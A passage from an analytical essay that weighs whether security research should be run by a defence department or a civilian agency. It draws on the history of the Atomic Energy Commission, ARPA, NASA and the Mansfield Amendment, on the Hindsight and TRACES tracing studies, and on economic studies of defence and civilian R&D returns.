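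Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The following January, five civilian commissioners took over the bombs, the Los Alamos laboratory and the factories that made bomb material. The law required a military officer to head the division responsible for weapons, which gave the services influence inside the commission. The services specified the kinds of weapon they needed, and the commission's laboratories designed them.

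After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners also opposed one. The military chiefs wanted the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman told the commission to go ahead. Its scientists tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The civilian commission gave Truman advice he would probably not have heard from the Pentagon, but it delayed his decision by a few months at most.

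Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s, and the weapons laboratories passed to the Department of Energy, where they remain. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), an essay by critics of military research, counted several billion dollars in the energy budget for nuclear weapons and naval reactors. In 1985 a presidential task group examined how the energy and defence departments ran the weapons programme. It found the arrangement broadly sound and suggested a joint council to improve coordination. Congress created the council the next year.

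For more than seventy years, a civilian host has supplied the armed forces with weapons that they adopted. This is strong evidence that defence departments are not the only bodies that can do so. It is weaker evidence about other technologies, because the law gave the commission a monopoly. A service that wanted a warhead could not design one in its own laboratory or order one from a company. If a civilian agency developed radios or aircraft, the services could ignore it and use their own suppliers.

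Nuclear weapons research also stayed secret under civilian control. The 1946 act created a special category of secret information that covered the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produced it. This case does not test the ARPA model, in which programme managers can drop one team and hire another. They would have much less freedom to do so with the weapons laboratories, which are permanent institutions with large staffs.

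### ARPA and the civilian space agency

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Army, Navy and Air Force were each pursuing their own rockets and satellites. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, created ARPA in February 1958 to bring the country's space projects under one office. President Eisenhower's scientific advisers wanted space exploration run by a civilian agency, which could publish its results and work with other countries more easily than the Pentagon could. Congress agreed, and NASA opened in October 1958. It grew out of an existing civilian agency for aeronautics, so it had laboratories and staff from the start.

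Under the law, the defence department kept space research that mainly concerned weapons or military operations, and NASA took the rest. ARPA transferred a weather satellite and other projects to NASA. In 1959 the department returned most military satellites to the services, chiefly the Air Force. Less than two years after it was founded, ARPA had lost most of the work McElroy had created it to do. It kept research on missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and new materials, and had to find other problems that the services were neglecting.

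In 1958 ARPA began paying an Army team under Wernher von Braun to develop the Saturn rocket. A year later Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, tried to cancel it because the armed forces had no clear use for such a large rocket. NASA did have a use for it, and took over both the rocket and the team in 1960. A later member of the Saturn family carried astronauts to the Moon. The work suffered in a defence department because it had a civilian customer but no military one, which fits David Mowery's argument about the importance of a buyer.

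NASA's later success does not show whether a civilian host manages research better, because after 1961 NASA received far more money for the race to the Moon than ARPA had ever had for space, and the Pentagon had kept the projects it most wanted. The split suggests that a government can divide a field between two hosts when it can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. Weather satellites and spy satellites, for example, had different users, even though both depended on rockets the military had developed.

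### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s the defence department was funding a great deal of university science, and students were protesting against its ties to universities. In November 1969 the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorised military spending for fiscal year 1970. Section 203 barred the department from using the money for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision is named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, but Southwick (1969) credited it to Senator J. William Fulbright in *New U.S. Law May Limit Harvard Defense Research*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper. Harvard had received $4.2 million from the department the year before, mostly for research with no direct military use.

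Mansfield thought universities had become too dependent on the military. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported his figures, which showed that the department planned to spend $311 million on academic research in 1970, against NSF's $277 million. He wanted to cut the department's spending to a quarter of NSF's by mid-1971, or about $69 million if NSF's budget stayed the same. He was happy for NSF to take over the research, but he also said that a fall in the total "would not be a national calamity".

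John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, replied that Mansfield's figure included applied and classified work, and that the department did not support more academic basic research than NSF. He also argued that NSF could not do a good job of funding the research the military needed unless its staff attended military briefings, visited laboratories and learned about the services' problems. Otherwise, he said, NSF would be an "ineffective middleman". His department had an interest in keeping the money, but his argument was reasonable for research that might soon help with a known military problem. It is weaker for pure mathematics, where there may be no military problem to discuss.

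### How the department applied the law

In December 1969 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, ordered managers to explain in writing how each project related to a military function. The department gave them no common standard for judging this. It asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider reviewing the doubtful cases, but the Academy did not want to judge research by its military relevance.

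Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out what had happened. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* came out in June 1970. It gives these results for basic research:

| Organisation | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
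| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

The outcome depended heavily on who judged the projects. One Army office disqualified 28 projects funded with 1970 money, and Army headquarters overruled half of those decisions. In the Navy's general physics programme, reviewers at the first two levels rejected only five of 200 projects, but the final number of rejections was 47. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 projects in astronomy and astrophysics, and then a senior official reinstated 73 of them because the work might help with communications and surveillance. Defence officials told GAO that people could make almost any project sound relevant by choosing the right phrases.

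Some of the rejected work looked far from the military's concerns. The Navy had spent 14 years supporting research on preventing tooth decay through diet, and the Army had funded abstract mathematics for about as long. The Air Force was studying the migration of whistling swans because the birds could hit aircraft. Other rejections are harder to justify on military grounds. The Navy dropped a project on radio stars after spending about $4.6 million on it, although GAO noted that its results were important for new types of navigation system. In most of the cases GAO described, officials thought the research was too far from an application or that a civilian agency should pay for it.

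ARPA interpreted the law more generously. Its director required each project to have at least one military application, but the agency did not draw up a list of military functions to check projects against. GAO questioned several of the results, including a planned $9.6 million for computer tools to help behavioural scientists, which it thought might suit NSF better. The director told Congress that ARPA had already reviewed its projects in 1967 and 1968 and pushed them towards defence needs, which may explain some of its perfect score. The pressure to show military relevance also affected ARPA's research on artificial intelligence.

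### How much research the amendment stopped

The direct cuts were small. Of the 434 disqualified projects, 220 had money from the 1970 budget, totalling $8.8 million of the $379 million available for basic research. Most of the $8.8 million had already gone to the projects or was supporting work in the services' own laboratories. The department cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending, about 0.6% of the basic research budget.

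GAO warned that one year's figures understated the effect, because many projects had run for a decade or more and would probably have continued. It also could not count the proposals that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal. The Air Force phased out its nuclear physics programme, in which it had disqualified 26 of 27 projects, and the Navy decided to drop its programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics.

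The department was cutting research for other reasons at the same time. Physics Today reported that basic and applied research faced a separate budget cut of 13% to 15% in 1970. A 13% cut to $379 million of basic research would come to $49 million, more than five times the value of the disqualified projects. An Air Force official said in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* that the budget had forced the cuts, and that the Air Force had used Section 203 mainly to decide where to make them. The services had also begun applying the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not require. Anyone looking only at the cancelled grants could easily blame the amendment for losses that would have happened anyway.

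The House Armed Services Committee complained in April 1970 that the rule was harming research that national security would need in five to ten years. The House voted to drop the rule, but Congress kept a weaker version for 1971. According to Science for the People, a project now needed only "a potential relationship" to a military function, and the defence secretary could decide whether it had one. In October 1970, Congress applied the same test to the research that defence companies do on their own initiative and charge to the government.

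Even so, the department's spending on basic research kept falling. Science for the People put the decline at nearly 50%, after inflation, between the peak in 1965–66 and the mid-1970s. The decline began several years before the amendment and continued after Congress had softened it, so the amendment cannot have been the main cause. Spending then recovered while the weaker rule was still in force. In 1980 George Gamota, a Pentagon research official, said academics most often asked him whether the amendment had stopped the department from supporting basic research, and he told them it had not.

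The episode complicates the argument that a defence host protects research from politics. In the 1950s a connection with the Pentagon helped scientists get money for work with no obvious use, but during the Vietnam War it made their work a target in Congress. Moving to a civilian host was also risky, because NSF had no duty to take on research the services dropped and needed a larger budget to do so. GAO noted that NSF's budget request for 1971 included an increase partly for this purpose.

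### The materials laboratories

One large programme, in materials research, did move to NSF. In the 1950s industrial research leaders urged the government to improve universities' facilities for studying materials, which required expensive equipment and people from several disciplines. Four universities proposed materials institutes in 1956, but the government turned them down, partly because officials doubted that it should put up buildings on campuses. Several agencies returned to the idea in 1958, according to the National Academies' *History of the Development of Interdisciplinary Materials Research Centers*. The defence department had reason to take part because its engineers needed materials that could survive harsh conditions, and *Physics Today* reported in 1962 that there was no ready stock of them.

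ARPA awarded the first three contracts in 1960, to Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania, and added nine more universities over the next few years. The contracts' goal was a better understanding of what gives materials their properties, and they set no targets for particular weapons. ARPA therefore acted much more like a patron of university science than the ARPA model suggests. At their peak in 1969, the laboratories supported 600 faculty members and 2,385 graduate students, according to the National Research Council's *The National Science Foundation's Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers Program* (2007).

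In 1972 NSF took over all twelve laboratories. The Mansfield Amendment may have encouraged the move without making it legally necessary, so the National Research Council's claim that the amendment forced it is probably too simple. ARPA had found all its projects relevant under the amendment's original rule, and by 1972 the rule was much weaker. The department had also been reconsidering its support for university research with no specific mission, and it reviewed the laboratories in 1971.

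This is the cleanest change of host among the historical cases, because the universities, the subject and much of the equipment stayed the same. NSF changed the management somewhat by creating a materials research division and asking the laboratories to organise their work around groups, each tackling a broad problem that needed several disciplines. The National Research Council thinks this produced more teamwork than there had been under ARPA. *Data on U.S. Materials Research Laboratories*, a 1990 survey by Roy and Devon, was more critical. They pointed out that NSF dropped the word "interdisciplinary" from the laboratories' name, and took this as a sign that it cared less about the goal. They also cited an earlier survey in which industrial leaders had rated most university materials laboratories as very modest at both interdisciplinary work and dealing with industry. ARPA had hosted the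 programme for most of its life by then, so NSF did not create these weaknesses.

NSF hired the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to evaluate the laboratories in 1976. MITRE had experts review 690 research papers and studied the citations of more than 2,000. It found that universities with NSF laboratories had better staff and equipment for materials research than universities without them. About 70% of the laboratories' materials research was unlike anything else that NSF supported at the same universities. Papers from the laboratories' core grants scored higher than papers from ordinary project grants for the quality of their procedures, but lower for their contribution to research or technology. There was no significant difference in overall innovation.

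MITRE compared two ways of awarding grants, so its results do not show whether the laboratories did better under NSF than under ARPA, but they suggest that four or more years under a civilian host had not ruined them. Eight of the original twelve kept their funding until NSF replaced the programme in the early 1990s, and NSF added five other universities before then. NSF also used the laboratories as a partial model for its later research centres. *From materials science to nanotechnology*, a history of Cornell's centres, traces this kind of university centre to ARPA's programme.

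The best-known discovery came during the handover. In the autumn of 1971 Douglas Osheroff, a graduate student at Cornell, noticed a strange kink in his measurements of very cold helium-3. By June 1972 he and his supervisors had evidence that the liquid had become a superfluid, which flows without friction, and the work later won a Nobel Prize. The National Research Council credits NSF's laboratories with the discovery, but the programme still belonged to ARPA when the experiments began. ARPA supported this research even though a strict reading of Section 203 would have made it hard to justify.

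None of these evaluations measured whether the armed forces adopted fewer of the laboratories' results after 1972, which is what a defence department would most want to know. The Department of Defense was still funding the field. Physics Today (1985) reported that it was putting $88 million into basic materials research that year, while NSF was spending about $107 million on materials, of which $28 million went to the laboratories. The services could still pay for the materials science they wanted without relying on NSF to choose it.

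The laboratories' successors have been at NSF much longer than the originals were at ARPA. In December 2025 a physicist's blog post, *The NSF MRSEC program* (2025), asked whether several pressures on NSF were ending the programme. The following July NSF announced $108 million for six new centres, according to Granted's *NSF Deploys $108 Million to Six New Materials Research Centers* (2026).

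## Tracing studies: which research ended up in weapons and products

Analysts can find out which research the armed forces use by starting with a finished weapon and working backwards. They list what is new in it, find out who had each idea and who paid for the work, and count how many ideas came from each source. The same method works for civilian products.

In the 1960s, the defence department traced the research behind 20 weapons and pieces of equipment. NSF then paid for a study of civilian inventions. The two studies reached almost opposite conclusions about which kind of research matters.

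### Project Hindsight

By the mid-1960s some people doubted that the defence department's research spending was worthwhile. They argued, among other things, that NASA and NSF already paid for so much science that the department could cut its own research significantly. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, ordered a study in July 1965. *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, reported the full results.

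Teams of the department's scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including ballistic missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Where they could, they compared each system with an older one that did the same job, and looked for science or technology that the older one lacked. They then asked engineers where each new idea had come from, interviewed the people the engineers named, and repeated this until they reached whoever had the idea first. Each team had about three months.

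The teams counted "events". An event began when somebody had a new idea and ended when tests or calculations first showed that it could work. The idea only had to be new to the people around the person who had it. Developing a prototype did not count.

Most of the tracing stopped at about 1945. If the older system had used a cruder form of a technology, the teams went back only to when engineers developed that system. They went further back for science, accepting some scientific events from as early as 1935.

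The Project Hindsight study documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of those that a longer search would have found. Improving a howitzer took only five to seven events, while upgrading the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II took about 50. In *Project Hindsight*, their summary of the study for *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson concluded that better weapons came mostly from many innovations working together. Only 10% of these innovations had existed when engineers designed the older systems.

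| Type of event | Share of the 710 |
|---|---|
| Technology | 91% |
| Science | 9% |
| Science with no practical direction ("undirected") | Under 0.5% |
| Aimed at the needs of a specific system | 61% |
| Aimed at a general technological need | 27% |
| Paid for directly by the defence department | 85% |
| Paid for by defence companies | 9% |

The categories overlap, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

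### Hindsight's evidence for a defence host

The Defense Department had paid for about 95% of the events, either directly or through companies that relied on its contracts. Between 1945 and 1963 it spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while companies and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. These other funders would have paid for nearly 40% of the events if every dollar had been equally likely to help a weapon designer. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that the department could not count on the rest of the economy for the knowledge its weapons needed.

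This is good evidence that research helps weapon designers more often when the funder has weapons in mind. It is weaker evidence about where to house the research, because the other funders mostly had other aims. Hindsight could have tested a civilian agency with a security mission, because two of its 20 systems were nuclear warheads designed by the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. But secrecy limited the team to a small sample of non-nuclear parts, so the study counted very little of the commission's weapons research.

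Hindsight also found that universities, companies and the department's own laboratories produced useful events roughly in proportion to the money they received. Within universities, however, three quarters of the events came from practical centres, such as MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, or from other programmes with a clear mission, although the centres received less than a quarter of universities' research money. The researchers whose results reached weapons usually knew what problems the engineers had. This supports the argument for keeping research close to the armed forces, though a civilian agency could also fund such centres.

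The study also gives a reason to keep several funders. In at least four cases, a scientist whose peers doubted an idea had to find a new laboratory and new money to pursue it, and the idea later became the dominant technology. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs more than one source of funds. A government that put all its security research in one department would have to provide multiple sources within that department.

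The counts were fairly repeatable. Two teams separately traced the Mark 46 torpedo and found essentially the same pattern of funders and costs, although one examined almost 40% more events. But both teams worked for the defence department, and a second count does not correct a bias in the records. The Minuteman II team reported that companies were happy to send evidence of their contributions because they wanted to make a profit. Government laboratories and universities were less forthcoming, so the study may have undercounted their work.

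### TRACES

The department's early results, released in 1966, worried supporters of basic science. NSF commissioned a reply from the IIT Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Chicago. The resulting report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them).

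The institute sorted events into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. Non-mission research was work done to understand something, with no particular use in mind. The institute went back further than 1945, tracing ferrites to crystal chemistry in 1895 and including some other events from the 1850s.

About 70% of the events in TRACES were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The IIT Research Institute concluded that all five innovations had originated in non-mission research.

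A longer window can produce such a reversal without any disagreement about the facts. Imagine an invention with 100 research events behind it:

| Years before the invention | Undirected events | Directed events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 30 |
| More than 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

An analyst who looks back 20 years finds 40 events and attributes 75% of them to directed research. Another analyst, who looks at the whole history, attributes 60% to undirected research.

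But the real studies differed in more than their time windows. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones occurred more than 20 years before the innovation. Excluding these events would reduce the non-mission share of events from 70% to roughly half, still far above Hindsight's figure for undirected science.

The choice of products probably explains much of the remaining gap. TRACES covered new kinds of inventions and followed each one only until it first appeared. Most of the systems in Hindsight were improved versions of existing weapons. The designers of a second missile can take the physics behind the first for granted, so a study of what they added will find mainly engineering.

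The studies also classified research differently. TRACES classified it by whether the researcher had a use in mind. Hindsight treated basic research as directed if it addressed a recognisable practical problem, particularly as part of an organised programme. The work of a physicist who joined a Navy radar programme out of curiosity could therefore count as directed in Hindsight and as non-mission in TRACES.

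The defence department acknowledged the limits of its study. Its final report, published a month before Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, estimated that directed basic research usually took about nine years to be used in a weapon. Some undirected research had taken 20 years or more, so the teams would have missed much of it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers not to draw conclusions about the long-term value of undirected science, and noted that nobody was likely to have invented the transistor without knowing quantum physics.

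Each study still favoured its sponsor. The defence department found that weapons depended on practical research paid for with defence money, and NSF's contractor found that inventions depended on the kind of research NSF funded. The choice of cases could have produced these results without any cheating, since the department naturally chose to study weapons and NSF had good reason to choose inventions with a long scientific history.

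TRACES labels research "non-mission" according to why people did it, whichever department paid for it. The defence department funded plenty of such research itself, so TRACES does not show that a civilian host is better.

### DARPA's famous successes

Most arguments for DARPA rely on less formal tracing. In 1990 and 1991 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, published a three-volume history of DARPA's technical accomplishments. DARPA paid for the work, and the subtitle of the first volume describes it as a review of "selected" projects. These histories help explain how particular programmes worked, but they were not designed to measure how often DARPA succeeds.

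Richard Van Atta, one of their authors, later co-edited *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* with Windham. The publisher's description gives a typical list of DARPA's achievements, including stealth drones, precision-guided weapons, portable GPS receivers, voice recognition, self-driving cars and the internet. DARPA contributed to all of these, but its share of the credit for each is harder to determine. The internet and GPS show why that share matters.

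DARPA has a strong claim to have started the internet. It paid for ARPANET, a network that linked research centres and sent messages between them as small, separate packets. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA also funded groups of researchers who shared their work openly and agreed on common standards. This gave the Internet Protocol, the set of rules computers use to address and send packets, an early lead over competing protocols.

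But ARPANET served a limited group of researchers. NSF built and expanded NSFNET, which connected many more universities. The National Research Council traces the internet to programmes at both DARPA and NSF. The World Wide Web, which brought most of the public online, came from CERN, a European physics laboratory with no military role. Because a defence agency started the internet and civilian institutions did much of the work that spread it, this history offers little evidence that either could have done as well alone.

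NSF sponsored work at MIT on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, before DARPA's Project MAC developed it in the 1960s. The National Research Council thinks computing benefited from having several federal funders because together they covered more technical approaches. That view is consistent with Hindsight's stories of rejected ideas.

DARPA contributed less to GPS than people often assume. ARPA paid for early work on Transit, a Navy system that let ships find their position from changes in the frequency of a satellite's radio signal, and then handed it over. Hindsight included Transit among its 20 systems and records that the first fully operational satellite reached orbit in December 1963. A decade later the defence department set up a joint programme, led by the Air Force, which combined Air Force and Navy ideas to create GPS. DARPA's main later contribution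 was to help make receivers small enough for soldiers to carry. Windham and Van Atta's publisher credits DARPA only with the portable receivers, but people repeating the claim easily turn it into "DARPA invented GPS".

Crediting GPS to the Air Force and Navy rather than DARPA weakens the case for the DARPA model but not the case for a defence host, because all three are part of the Defense Department. Stealth was also developed within the department. DARPA funded Have Blue, the aircraft that demonstrated the idea, and the Air Force turned it into an operational aircraft. The internet is a better test of whether the host matters, because a civilian agency had a large part in it.

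### The missing failures

Even a fair list of successes would not show which host is better, because it leaves out how many programmes each agency ran. Suppose a defence agency can name 20 successes from 400 programmes and a civilian agency can name five from 50. Their success rates are 5% and 10%, so the civilian agency has the better record despite its shorter list. A comparison should also account for what the programmes cost. DARPA is much older and larger than ARPA-E, so it should have a much longer list even if the two are equally good at choosing research.

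A list also leaves out what would have happened without DARPA. Other people were developing packet networks in the 1960s, including a team at Britain's civilian National Physical Laboratory. Some kind of internet would probably have appeared anyway, though perhaps later and with less open standards. DARPA's contribution is the difference between that internet and the real one, but nobody can observe that difference.

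Hindsight had the same weakness. Its teams started with weapons that the services had bought or were developing, so they never looked for research that led nowhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering replied that failure is extremely difficult to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, but the teams traced guidance systems, rocket engines and onboard computers in later weapons back to it. An analyst who counted Navaho as a failure would miss most of its value. This is a good reason to record what cancelled programmes produced, but not to leave them out of the study. Auditors of some recent DARPA programmes have followed both successes and disappointments.

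### A few very large successes

DARPA's defenders have a good reply to the complaint about failures. An agency that takes big risks should expect most of its programmes to fail, just as a venture capital firm expects to lose money on most of its investments. If the internet alone was worth more than everything DARPA has ever spent, a success rate of 5% or even 1% would be acceptable. On this view, the right measure is total value of the results minus total cost.

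Hindsight gave each event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way of welding aluminium. Equal weighting made some sense within a single weapon, where every part had to work, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted that an event that helped many weapons must be worth more. When it tried to estimate the value of research, it compared large gains from single systems with the department's whole $10 billion research bill. To match one new ship's radar, for example, the Navy would have needed at least 40 of the old type, 39 of them on extra ships. The Navy would never have bought those ships, so the comparison exaggerates the saving, but DARPA's defenders recommend the same basic approach.

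Tracing works better for deciding whether an agency was worth its cost than for comparing two hosts. DARPA and NSF cannot both take credit for the full value of the internet, and there is no agreed way to divide it. Very large successes are also so rare that luck strongly affects which agency gets one. If two equally good agencies each run 200 programmes, and every programme has a one in 200 chance of a historic success, each agency has a 63% chance of at least one. There is a 46% chance that only one of the two agencies will have a historic success, even though neither the hosts nor the methods made any difference.

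## Statistical studies: what defence and civilian research money produce

Economists can avoid the main weakness of tracing studies by starting with all the research a government funded, including the failures. They then check whether firms, industries or the whole economy did better after funding increased.

The effects of research money are hard to measure because governments do not hand it out at random. They may spend more on a field that is about to advance anyway, or cut budgets in a recession that is also slowing productivity. Economists therefore look for changes in funding that happened for unrelated reasons. Most have compared more money with less, which does little to help a government decide which department should spend it. A few have compared funders, and one team has compared two ways of running a programme inside the US Air Force.

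### US research budgets since the Second World War

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023; last revised December 2025) examines what happened to the US economy after Congress changed research budgets. Its main measure is total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. This rises when firms find better ways of doing things, so it should reflect useful knowledge wherever in the business sector it is used.

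They collected the research appropriations of the defence department, the energy department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NSF from 1947 to 2019. These five agencies typically account for about 90% of federal research spending. They then identified 257 large changes (rises of at least 5% or cuts of at least 2.5% after inflation) and read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They dropped 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus, and kept those with a longer-term motive, such as Ronald Reagan's military build-up and Richard Nixon's "war on cancer".

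The next step was to follow productivity for up to 15 years after each change. In simplified form, they estimated this equation separately for each number of quarters h:

y(t+h) = c(h) + γ(h) × z(t) + controls + error

Here y is productivity and z(t) is the change in appropriations in quarter t, divided by the existing stock of research capital. Research capital is the accumulated value of past research, less an allowance for knowledge going out of date. γ(h), the coefficient of interest, is the effect on productivity h quarters later. The controls include earlier productivity, public and private research capital, news about military spending, and share prices in industries such as technology and health. Share prices matter because investors often notice a promising technology before it affects productivity, and Congress might notice it too.

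After an increase in non-defence research, productivity barely moved for several years and then rose slowly. By the end of the 15 years, it was about 0.2% higher for an increase that had raised the government's research capital by 1%. The number of new PhDs in science and engineering and an index of valuable patents also rose over this period, roughly as one would expect if the research itself was responsible for the productivity gain.

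Increases in defence research funding, by contrast, raised productivity somewhat between the second and eighth years. Productivity then fell back, but this fall was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Part of the gain from non-defence research might have come from the schools and roads that state governments built in the same years. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed this and estimated the direct effect of each kind of research:

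| | Non-defence research | Defence research |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on productivity of 1% more government research capital | 0.10% | −0.07% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.04% to 0.19% | −0.27% to 0.40% |
| Highest extra spending on basic research, per extra dollar | 32 cents | Not given |
| Highest extra spending on development, per extra dollar | Not given | 66 cents |

The paper's preferred estimate for non-defence research is slightly higher, at 0.11%. Government research capital has averaged about 6% of GDP, so an extra dollar of it adds about $1.80 (0.11/0.06) to GDP each year. Across the paper's reliable estimates, the return is between 140% and 210% a year, before subtracting about 16% for depreciation. This is very high; the best comparable estimate the paper cites for private research is 55%.

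The study gives no return for defence research because the estimates were too imprecise. Readers could easily mistake this for a finding that defence research does nothing for the economy. In the table, the interval for defence runs from a sizeable loss to a gain four times as large as the central estimate for non-defence research. The evidence that non-defence research raises productivity is good, but the evidence that defence research does less is much weaker. The study's estimate that government research accounts for a fifth of postwar productivity growth rests on the assumption that defence research contributed nothing.

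### Why the two kinds of research might differ

Secrecy is one plausible reason, and NASA and NIH also have offices that help companies use their results. The two budgets also fund different work. When Congress raised defence appropriations, most of the extra went to development, while at the peak more than half of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic and applied research. Defence research may also take more than 15 years to reach civilian firms.

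NASA received the largest share of the extra non-defence money, and much of its work in the 1960s was large-scale engineering by contractors, which has more in common with missile development than with research funded by NSF grants. When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only NASA's appropriations, productivity still rose by about 0.2%, though more slowly. This suggests that engineering for a government mission can have large spillovers when its results are fairly open. But NASA's growth coincided with the space race, which also affected much else, and the results without NASA are much less precise. In the version that estimates defence and non-defence effects together, leaving out NASA makes both estimates too uncertain to be useful.

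Increases in defence research are also harder to study because other spending tends to rise with them. A dollar of extra defence research capital came with up to 93 cents of extra non-defence research capital, as well as large purchases of military equipment. Sputnik, for example, led Congress to spend more on both missiles and science.

Fieldhouse and Mertens classify research by purpose rather than by department, which is the most important detail for the choice of host. They count the energy department's nuclear weapons work as defence and its civilian energy and physics research as non-defence. Their comparison gives a government some reason to spend more on civilian research, but it does not show what would happen if a civilian agency took over security research. Medical research may raise productivity more than missile research does, but NIH would not necessarily get more civilian benefit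 from missile research than the Pentagon does.

### The missing military value

Productivity and patents measure spillovers. The armed forces pay for defence research mainly to get better weapons and equipment, whose value hardly appears in either measure.

The Navy could spend $100 million on a better sonar, keep the design secret and detect submarines it would otherwise have missed, without making any business more productive or publishing a patent. An economist who looked only at productivity and patents would conclude that the Navy had wasted its money. In the formula from the section on theory, the economist would have measured S, the spillover, but left out U, the value of the result to the armed forces, and the chance that they adopt it.

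The omission could easily be large enough to change the conclusion. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that a dollar invested in non-defence research yields about $7.43 of extra GDP over time, with future gains discounted at 7% a year. If defence research had no spillovers, each dollar would have to produce more than $7 of military benefits to match this. For the sonar, the Navy would need to value the improvement at about $743 million. A return that high is possible for a system that protects a fleet, but doubtful for a marginal improvement to a radio.

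The $7.43 figure for non-defence research is also incomplete. It leaves out, for example, much of the benefit of NIH's research, because people value living longer well beyond any effect on what they produce at work. A fair comparison that adds a large sum for national security to the military figure would also have to add the benefits missing from the civilian one.

None of this settles the choice of host, because military value depends on the research itself and whether anyone adopts it. If a civilian agency developed the same sonar and the Navy bought it, U would be the same. Studies of spillovers would favour a civilian host only if they showed that it gets more civilian benefit from the same kind of work, and even then the gain would have to outweigh any fall in adoption.

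### Does defence research displace private research?

Public research money can discourage private research, an effect economists call crowding out. A firm may accept a government contract for work it would have paid for itself, or government projects may bid up the wages of scarce engineers. The opposite, crowding in, happens when firms spend more of their own money because public research gives them ideas, equipment or the prospect of a sale.

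In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) compared private research spending with earlier government funding, using data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are growing or struggling, so the researchers relied on predicted changes in defence research, which should depend more on military and political events than on an industry's prospects.

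The study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect known as crowding in. The additional private research raised productivity. ITIF (2021), summarising an earlier version of the study, reported that each dollar of defence research in the United States led to almost 52 cents of additional private research, compared with 10 cents per euro in France.

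The same percentage effect can produce very different amounts of private research per public dollar. Suppose the government funds $100 million of research in each of two industries, and firms spend $100 million of their own in one and $20 million in the other. If the government adds $10 million to each and private spending grows by 5%, firms add $5 million in the first industry and $1 million in the second. A country whose firms already do a lot of research therefore tends to get more additional private research for each public dollar.

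Moretti and colleagues also found that government funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. Economists would normally count this as a benefit, but a defence ministry might not if the foreign firms supply a rival. The ministry could respond by classifying more of the research.

These results seem more favourable to defence research than those of Fieldhouse and Mertens, but the two studies partly agree. In the American data, a dollar of extra defence research capital raised private research capital by up to 85 cents after about five years, while the peak for non-defence research was 20 cents. The defence gain did not last, and private research capital later fell by up to 88 cents. The studies' results may also differ because of their scope. If defence contracts draw engineers from the car industry into aerospace, a study that compares industries will record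 the gain in aerospace but could miss the loss in cars, while a study of the whole economy includes both.

The European economists Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò recently repeated the exercise with a simpler method in *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*. They used data from 1981 to 2022 for 17 OECD countries, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not the United States or Britain, to estimate the effect of a one-off increase in defence research worth 1% of GDP. Private research showed no clear change at first, then grew to a peak around the ninth year. In the EU countries, the total increase in private research approached 2% of GDP. The effect was stronger in countries that already innovated a lot, such as Germany and Japan, than in countries such as Italy and Spain.

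An increase of 1% of GDP is far larger than these countries' current defence research budgets, so the size of the estimated effect is extrapolated from much smaller changes. Kraemer and colleagues also assume that governments set defence research budgets for non-economic reasons, and acknowledge that this assumption needs more work. The long delay is more convincing, because it agrees with the slow effects that Fieldhouse and Mertens found for non-defence research.

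Both studies of crowding in suggest that a government can spend more on defence research without simply replacing private research, at least for several years. They do not compare defence research with similar work under a civilian agency, so they give no reason to prefer a defence department or a civilian agency as the host.

### The local effects of wartime contracts

The Second World War brought a much larger change in research funding than anything since, and it ended abruptly. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used records of all inventions funded by OSRD, the civilian office that organised wartime research. They compared technologies and counties that received a lot of OSRD money with those that received less.

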